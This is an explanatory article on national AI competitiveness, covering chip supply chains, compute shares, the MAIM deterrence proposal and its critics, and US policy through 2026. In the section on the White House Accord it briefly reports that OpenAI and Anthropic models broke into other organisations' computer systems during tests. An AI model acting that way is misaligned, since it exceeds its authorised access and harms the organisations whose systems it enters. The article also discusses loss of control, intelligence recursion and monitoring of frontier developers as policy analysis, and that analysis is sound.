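# Competitiveness in national AI strategy: building domestic capability, securing compute, and the trade-off with safety

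## What it takes for a country to be competitive in AI

Competitiveness in AI is a country's ability to build, run and use advanced AI at least as well as its rivals. Many governments now make it an aim of national strategy. They pay for chip factories and data centres, change visa rules to attract researchers, and loosen or tighten regulation, whichever they expect will help their own firms.

A country can be competitive in AI in three senses, and it can do well in one while doing badly in another. The first is having the best models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The second is being able to make or obtain the chips, buildings, power, people and money that AI requires. The third is using AI widely in offices, factories and armed forces, regardless of who built it.

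The United States releases the most notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 50 from the United States in 2025, against 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, and its staff pick the entries by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or citations. The count therefore measures breadth more than who has the best model. The best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

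Countries rank differently on AI use. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th for the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, far behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. But the same chapter also cites a survey in which 56% of American adults use generative AI, so whether Americans really lag depends on which survey is right. Still, a country doesn't need to train leading models to use them heavily. Its people can rent access from a foreign developer, or download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can copy and run. If they rent, the foreign firm or its government can cut them off. Countries that worry about this want "sovereign AI", which is infrastructure or models that they own or control, so that no outsider can withdraw them.

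Taiwan and the Netherlands are not major producers of frontier models, but nobody can build one at scale without what their companies make.

### The inputs, and who holds them

A country can hold an input to AI through firms headquartered there or through production on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records both where each element's suppliers are headquartered and where production happens. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while four have production in Vietnam. Neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. The United States and China have firms in most or all layers of the chain, while most other countries are strong in a few areas and depend on foreign suppliers for the rest.

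The chain starts with chip design. AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and American firms design most of them. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The other large Western designers, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American, while China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips that year. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable. Designers also need specialised programs to lay out the circuits. MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, lists the tools of two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, as a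 chokepoint (a step where one or a few suppliers can hold up everyone else).

The hardest chipmaking machine to get is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The United States and several allies keep these machines from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking equipment to named countries or buyers.

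The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other firms' designs. One foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, most of them in Taiwan. Engineers label each generation of the manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser and generally better chips. MacroPolo names only TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as able to produce chips at 5 nanometres and below in volume. American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it has to use a separate manufacturing chain, which Epoch AI describes as stuck on processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class. TSMC is also expanding in Arizona, Japan and Germany, where governments have offered subsidies.

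A finished AI chip also needs memory that can feed data to the calculating part (the "logic") fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make most of this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then does the advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In the last two years, packaging has limited AI chip production more than the fabs have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch expects that shortage to last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components.

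How easily AI chip designers can get more of each input depends on who else is buying it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Almost no other HBM buyers were left to outbid, so getting more memory required new production lines. HBM is even scarcer for Chinese companies. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before a new round of American controls closed that market. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM in 2026 will be 73 times Huawei's.

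Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, followed by Germany (529), the United Kingdom (523) and China (449). Stanford HAI warns that this count ignores how large each site is and how much computing it does, so it doesn't show that Germany is ahead of China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, and is now the usual unit for adding up different chips. The Inner Mongolia site has 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

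Unlike the earlier inputs, electricity has no dominant supplier. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York state. About 11.8 gigawatts of that is for the chips, and the rest covers cooling, networking and other equipment. A country's competitiveness in electricity depends on how quickly it can add power plants and grid connections. The Next Web lists energy infrastructure among the areas where China leads.

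No country can monopolize the supply of AI researchers, because they can move. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. China leads in papers, citations and patents granted, and Stanford HAI finds that China had 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

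All of this requires capital, and the American lead in private investment looks enormous. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China and $20.9 billion in Europe, including $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom. The United States received 83% of the world total and 23 times as much as China.

The ratio of 23 to 1 is probably too high, though. The figures cover private financing rounds, such as venture capital, and so leave out China's government guidance funds, which invest state money both for profit and to serve the government's strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025, so the state may well have been the larger source. Together the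 two sums come to about $316 billion, still less than half of the $757.3 billion that American companies raised privately from 2013 to 2025. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both Chinese figures.

The private investment figures also miss a lot of American money, because no financing round takes place when Google or Microsoft builds a data centre out of its own earnings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year by the spring of 2026, nearly three times the private investment total for 2025. Direct public spending in the West is small next to either number. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI over the twelve years to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in European public contracts. The United States clearly leads in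 capital, but the public data don't support a precise ratio.

### Why compute gets the most attention

Governments argue about compute more than about any other input. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes from AI chips in data centres. More compute tends to produce better models, so developers have increased the amount used to train notable models by several orders of magnitude over more than a decade. Compute also determines how many people or automated agents a finished model can serve at once.

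Compute is also unusually easy for a state to act on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Officials can detect it, since large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of power. They can deny people access to it, because chips are physical objects, and they can count it. Its supply chain also runs through a few firms, so a rule that binds those firms affects almost everyone. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict, because people can copy them.

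*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. While the shortage lasts, securing chips matters more, because any chip one country gets is unavailable to the others.

The latest national shares of AI compute come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and domestic production data. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on where large clusters of chips stood in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. Both counts put the American share at several times China's,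 but their methods differ, so the drop from 15% to 10% isn't evidence that China's share fell.

China's real share could be higher than either count suggests. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Epoch's smuggling estimate does not include these rentals.

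Renting also makes national shares of AI compute harder to interpret in general. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. A data centre in a third country counts towards that country's share even if an American company owns the chips and a Chinese customer rents them. Ownership is easier to trace. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A large national share doesn't necessarily mean a large capacity to train frontier models, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers of those models.

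A country's share of AI compute can also change fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If growth held steady at that rate, roughly 60% of all AI compute ever sold would be less than a year old. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind within a year or two unless it can make enough of its own. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

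People who agree on these facts still take four different positions on what governments should do. The first is to pursue competitiveness alongside deterrence (dissuading a rival state from seeking AI dominance by threatening a costly response) and nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors). The second, which has been American policy since 2025, is to outrun rivals. The third is self-reliance, which China and many middle powers favour. The fourth is to slow frontier development, either while holding a lead or by agreement. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether states can buy chip-making, compute and talent, how secure a lead is, and whether competition leads developers to put less effort into safety.

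## Competitiveness as one of three pillars of strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should pursue competitiveness together with deterrence and nonproliferation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

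"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could overpower all the others. Its developers might also lose control of it. Terrorists could do great harm with much weaker systems, for instance by using them to design a virus or attack a power grid.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to counter the danger from rival states with a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might quietly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or bomb it. Each government knows this and so, in theory, doesn't try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, but a nuclear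 power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first to stop a project it fears.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave this way by default, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and break. They also want governments to make the standoff more stable by telling each other which projects they find threatening and how they would respond, putting large data centres far from cities, and developing ways to inspect them.

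Nonproliferation addresses the threat from terrorists and other rogue actors, and borrows from controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track high-end AI chips. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and add safeguards that block dangerous requests.

### What the competitiveness chapter proposes

The chapter on competitiveness starts from the claim that a country's strength will depend heavily on how well it adopts AI. Its military proposals begin with drones. Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and many of the parts, so an army that relies on them could run short in a war with China. The chapter recommends that states secure supply chains that a rival can't cut.

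The paper also recommends that armed forces use AI in command and control, the system through which commanders gather information, decide and give orders. AI can speed up all of this, and a slower army's orders may arrive after the situation has changed. But the paper advises caution. An officer who has to approve hundreds of machine recommendations under pressure will probably stop reading them and approve them without real oversight.

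The paper's largest economic proposal is to make high-end AI chips in the United States, because a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply from TSMC. That would hurt the United States more than China, since Huawei already has to manage without TSMC. Domestic production costs more, so the plan needs public money, and how much chip-making subsidies can achieve is a separate empirical question. The paper also proposes easier immigration for AI scientists, because American developers rely on researchers from abroad, many of them from China.

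Another proposal, less familiar as industrial policy, is a body of law for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps without waiting for instructions. Existing law is written for people and companies. Hendrycks and colleagues want basic constraints on agents that follow the spirit of that law, such as a duty to take reasonable care not to harm the public. Clear rules would probably also help adoption, since businesses will hesitate to hand work to agents if it is unclear who pays when one causes damage.

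Competitiveness also depends on political stability. If AI replaces workers quickly, many people could lose their incomes and bargaining power within a few years, and the country may then struggle to do anything else the chapter describes. The paper therefore counts measures to reduce disruption from automation and improve public decisions as part of competitiveness.

### How the pillars fit together

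Deterrence limits the rivalry between great powers, and competitiveness covers what they do within those limits. No state tries to reach superintelligence alone, because its rivals would wreck the attempt. Instead, states compete over chips, drones and the spread of AI through the economy, where falling behind harms a country but doesn't threaten its survival.

This also explains why Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for American developers protecting their model weights from terrorists, but not from the intelligence services of China and Russia. Complete protection against a superpower would mean removing foreign researchers who might pass on secrets, and they judge that losing those researchers would do more harm than the secrecy is worth.

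Imperfect security also helps deterrence, because a state can only sabotage a project it can see and reach. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then watch each other's projects and stop one with a cyberattack rather than a missile.

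*Superintelligence Strategy* concedes one conflict between the pillars. Competitive pressure can lead developers to give safeguards lower priority, yet nonproliferation depends on those safeguards to stop a terrorist from simply asking a model for help. At most, the scheme removes the pressure that comes from a race to superintelligence, and firms and governments still compete over everything else.

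### Telling ordinary strength from a bid for dominance

The ceiling works only if each side can tell when the other is about to exceed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a hypothetical scenario in which China stockpiles high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and American agencies mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

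Arnold also worries about the opposite mistake, that an agency watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms, which can't be seen from the air. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

The competitiveness chapter makes the first mistake more likely. It recommends that every state secure a large supply of chips, make more of them at home and bring AI into its armed forces, which a country preparing a bid for dominance would also do.

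In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw the line at an activity, "intelligence recursion", rather than at a stock of hardware. In an intelligence recursion, a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI with no humans doing the research. Inspections could distinguish this from ordinary consumer services, which look different from the inside. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

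This narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. Delaney points out that recursion is a matter of degree, since a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually without crossing an obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also report that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead could become a durable one. The weakest point in the design is probably that the act that would justify sabotage is part of the ordinary business plan of the companies that a competitiveness policy supports.

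Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because a blackout is public and happens on a particular day, while the automation of research happens gradually inside private companies, and a foreign government would have to infer it.

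### Data centres as targets

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A country that follows the competitiveness chapter and concentrates its compute at home therefore also gives its rivals targets. Data centres in the Gulf have already come under attack.

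*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts this and proposes limiting the harm by building the largest data centres far from cities, where an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. But that distance also makes an attack easier to order, so the remedy relies on the threat of sabotage to deter everyone from provoking one.

A government that cares about competitiveness will want to protect its investment. Delaney lists policies for a country that would rather race than live under MAIM: harden data centres in advance, learn to spread training runs over many sites, and commit to severe retaliation against any attack. A country might adopt most of these anyway, simply because data centres are expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection would divert a lot of time and money from AI development. That is true in the short run, but it is a weaker reason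 to hold back once a country has a comfortable lead or its rivals have begun to protect their own projects.

Building more data centres could also weaken the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a developer could move training to another site after losing the first one. The more large data centres a country has, the more of them a rival must disable to stop training.

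### Whom export controls are for

Hendrycks and colleagues place export controls in two of their pillars. In the nonproliferation chapter, the controls are meant to keep chips from rogue actors, but the example of smuggling concerns chips that go to China. The competitiveness chapter also includes export controls in its overview of how a state builds strength. The paper treats China as a superpower rather than a rogue actor, and deterrence depends on such superpowers being able to watch and sabotage American projects.

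The two purposes call for different rules. To keep chips from terrorists, a government needs to know where each chip is and who uses it, and it could in principle sell to any Chinese buyer that accepts checks on both. To keep ahead of China, it has to refuse even buyers it trusts completely.

Refusing the sale also affects deterrence. A state has the strongest motive for sabotage when it expects a rival to leave it far behind. Delaney argues that China may see no need to attack if it believes it can copy American advances quickly. Russia, heains, may have more reason to attack than China because it can't compete in AI by other means. Stolen weights could help China keep up, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. But without enough chips, it might be unable to make full use of what it stole. Controls that hold China back could therefore increase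 its interest in sabotage, unless they hold it back so far that it can no longer monitor or reach American projects.

Export controls may still be justified if a government decides that the advantage is worth the added tension. It should then defend them as a way to stay ahead, because the argument about terrorists supports a much narrower policy.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Eight days after the paper appeared, RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, published the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In it, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as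 well continue and hope the rival doesn't attack. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, they wrote, each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might strike on a false alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the last point by saying that the suspicion comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against them, and agreed warnings and inspections would make that less dangerous. On costs, they argue that sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race, because it slows the project, makes the state spend money on defences, and steers it away from recursion and towards less risky methods. This claim is more modest than the original paper's, which was that the threat would keep anyone from making the bid at all, but Hendrycks and Khoja still expect most states to back down.

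Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they think rests on seven conditions. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line that triggers a response, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three are uncertain: whether the means to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether a counterattack would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under human control. They add that a state planning sabotage could itself be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer American dominance to risking a nuclear response.

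Some of these objections fail. MAIM involves no retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether the means to retaliate would survive, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. The problems of the unclear line and the hidden project remain. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum essay, uses game theory to argue that the scheme does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

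Delaney has tried to put numbers on the dispute. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and he breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

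Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions that is too low, because the second step already includes a six-month delay, and the first two steps alone come to 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that the United States gives way. These are one researcher's judgements, and he doesn't claim they are more. Even so, they show that a careful critic can think MAIM is unlikely to work as proposed and still give it a substantial chance of changing what states do.

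### What other strategists would keep

The critics raise few objections to competitiveness. Wildeford and Delaney endorse it along with nonproliferation. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND commentators, later proposed his own strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which includes continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind. Instead of threatening sabotage, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would hide, disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise bases its proposal on a more resilient AI industry.

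A resilient industry is much easier to combine with competitiveness, because the government can protect what it has paid for. Whether it is safer depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no country gaining a complete advantage. If he is right, no country needs to be able to stop a rival's project overnight. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, hardened and hidden data centres would leave rivals with no moderate way to respond, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation.

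There is little sign that any government has adopted the three-part scheme. Mazarr judges that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese officials describe them as expecting a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. Governments do have some of the policies the paper recommends, such as export controls and subsidies for fabs, but the American versions of both predate the paper.

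Only one of the three original authors, Hendrycks, signed the reply of September 2025. It keeps the whole scheme but presents MAIM as temporary: it would hold off a destabilising race for some years until states can verify each other's conduct. On this view, deterrence comes first because suspicious governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason. If they pursue competitiveness without deterrence, they will be in a race for superintelligence with no agreed stopping point.

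## The case for outrunning rivals: United States policy since 2025

The Trump administration has embraced an AI race. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as America's AI Action Plan, starts from the premise that the United States is competing for "global dominance" in AI and must win.

### Why the lead comes first

The White House bases part of its case on standards, arguing in the plan's introduction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." A foreign bank or ministry that adopts American chips and models writes software for them and trains staff on them, so after a few years it can't easily switch. Nvidia's CUDA software already keeps customers this way. If foreign institutions adopt Chinese systems first, China gets the same advantage.

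A lead in AI should bring economic and military strength. Sales pay for the next round of chips and data centres, and armed forces with better AI can plan, spy and defend their networks more effectively than their opponents.

The lead could also help with safety. A country whose companies reach a dangerous capability first can study it before its rivals have it. The Action Plan's section on testing makes a similar point, that the risks in American frontier models probably preview what adversaries will have soon. A country well ahead also has time to stop and fix a problem, which a country that is behind does not. The country behind also cannot control how careful the leader is.

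On this view, restraint is a mistake because American law doesn't reach Chinese laboratories. If Washington slows its own firms and China keeps going, the dangerous system will still be built in China. Business Standard's *US AI accord* quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins." He has rejected calls for more regulation on the grounds that it would hinder the United States against China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

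The argument about safety is the weakest of these. A lead makes anyone safer only if the leader eventually gives up some of it to take precautions, and the Action Plan doesn't specify how large a lead the United States would need before doing so. The argument about restraint also depends on the assumption that China would race whatever the United States did.

Still, the position has wide support in Washington. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that, at a Senate hearing in June, both parties favoured keeping the country's lead in AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that "the nation that leads in AI will set the terms of the world's economy." Tim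 Scott, who chairs the banking committee, said the country must not let any adversary gain a technological edge.

Industry leaders welcomed the plan too. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. The chip designer Arm praised its support for data centres and exports. Both companies would gain from faster building and wider use of AI, so their approval is weak evidence that the plan would benefit everyone else.

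### What the Action Plan contains

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA archive copy, 2025) makes recommendations to federal agencies in three parts: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It has no legal force of its own, so each agency has to act on its share, and some of the work needs money from Congress.

The part on innovation is largely about removing rules. Agencies would repeal regulations that hinder AI and review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition regulator, opened under President Biden. But the White House thinks slow adoption by large organisations now holds the country back more than any shortage of good models. It therefore recommends test zones where companies can try AI tools quickly and wants the Defense Department to automate more of its routine work. It supports open-weight models partly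 because they could become the standard abroad. This part also includes some safety research into why models produce the outputs they do, since the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

The infrastructure part responds to China's rapid expansion of its power grid while American capacity has stagnated. Data centres would be exempt from some environmental reviews and could be built on federal land. Power companies would keep existing plants open for longer, and chip factories would continue to receive subsidies, with fewer conditions. Military and intelligence agencies would get data centres that can resist attack by the most capable foreign states. This protection is hard to reconcile with the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which every major project remains vulnerable to sabotage.

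Under the plan, the United States would sell AI to its allies and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Officials would explore ways to check where exported chips are, and would extend controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that undercut the controls could face tariffs. Trump has since allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. The plan also includes measures that Hendrycks and colleagues class as nonproliferation, such as testing whether frontier models can help with weapons and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it sets no limit like theirs on how far a state may go. It does not propose easier immigration for researchers, and the administration has since put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas.

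Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. One limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second speeds up permits for data centres and offers financial support to very large ones, and the third sets up an export programme. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in January, lists what agencies had done by then. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI. It had also committed $75 million to open AI models for science, and Nvidia had added $77 million.

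The largest scientific project, the Genesis Mission, began separately with an order Trump signed in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, research data and AI models in one platform for scientists. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one important scientific problem. The mission extends the race to scientific discovery with AI, and it uses resources the government already owns, especially the national laboratories and decades of their data. Like the Action Plan, the order depends on Congress for new money.

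### The attempt to override state laws

American states can pass their own AI laws, and supporters of the AI race worry that developers will have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. Only Congress or a court can set a state law aside. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The administration then turned to its existing powers. Under the Action Plan, agencies that award AI funding would consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state laws interfere with its duties. The plan also commits the federal government not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it does not define "prudent".

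An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a Justice Department memorandum of 13 October merges its work into a broader task force, which also handles criminal cases and the misuse of AI by foreign states. The new body will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI.

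Lawsuits can overturn particular state laws but can't replace them with a national standard. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. If the administration won in court before Congress acted, developers would face fewer rules but would still lack a single clear set.

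### Selling American AI abroad

The export programme puts the argument about standards into practice. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the State Department then help to arrange deals for the packages it selects. A government that might otherwise buy Chinese equipment piece by piece could get a working American system with financing.

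In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promoted American AI exports at a summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes them as "sovereign" AI for allies and rejects global governance of the technology. An American package is sovereign in the usual sense only if the buyer can keep running it after Washington objects. But the exports are strategically valuable to the United States largely because buyers continue to depend on American suppliers.

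Pax Silica, a related alliance of countries with advanced technology companies, aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy and manufactured parts. American officials announced an expansion in June 2026, according to The National (2026).

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During 2026 the administration began to ask more of AI developers, though on terms they could accept. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes an order of 2 June under which the government asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials met the large developers in August to settle a framework for frontier models but kept the text private, and that smaller developers complained.

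Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the vastly superhuman systems that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. An order issued the same day requires federal agencies to use the term where the law allows.

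The Accord is one page long. A company that signs it agrees to four layers of checks:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team tests whether that monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator tests it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

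There is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. The text leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later.

The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So only Google and Meta have joined from the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Microsoft's absence matters more for any frontier model it trains itself than for the servers it rents out.

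On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," according to a post quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report, starting from 15 October, when its charter was adopted, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. Clayton will also have to settle disputes among Cabinet factions that Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided."

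At its first meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and how developers control their models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will design a system through which developers warn the government of hacks and other failures. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but they discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the charter raises the question of whether reporting should become a legal duty, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. It also calls for an assessment of the harm from excessive regulation.

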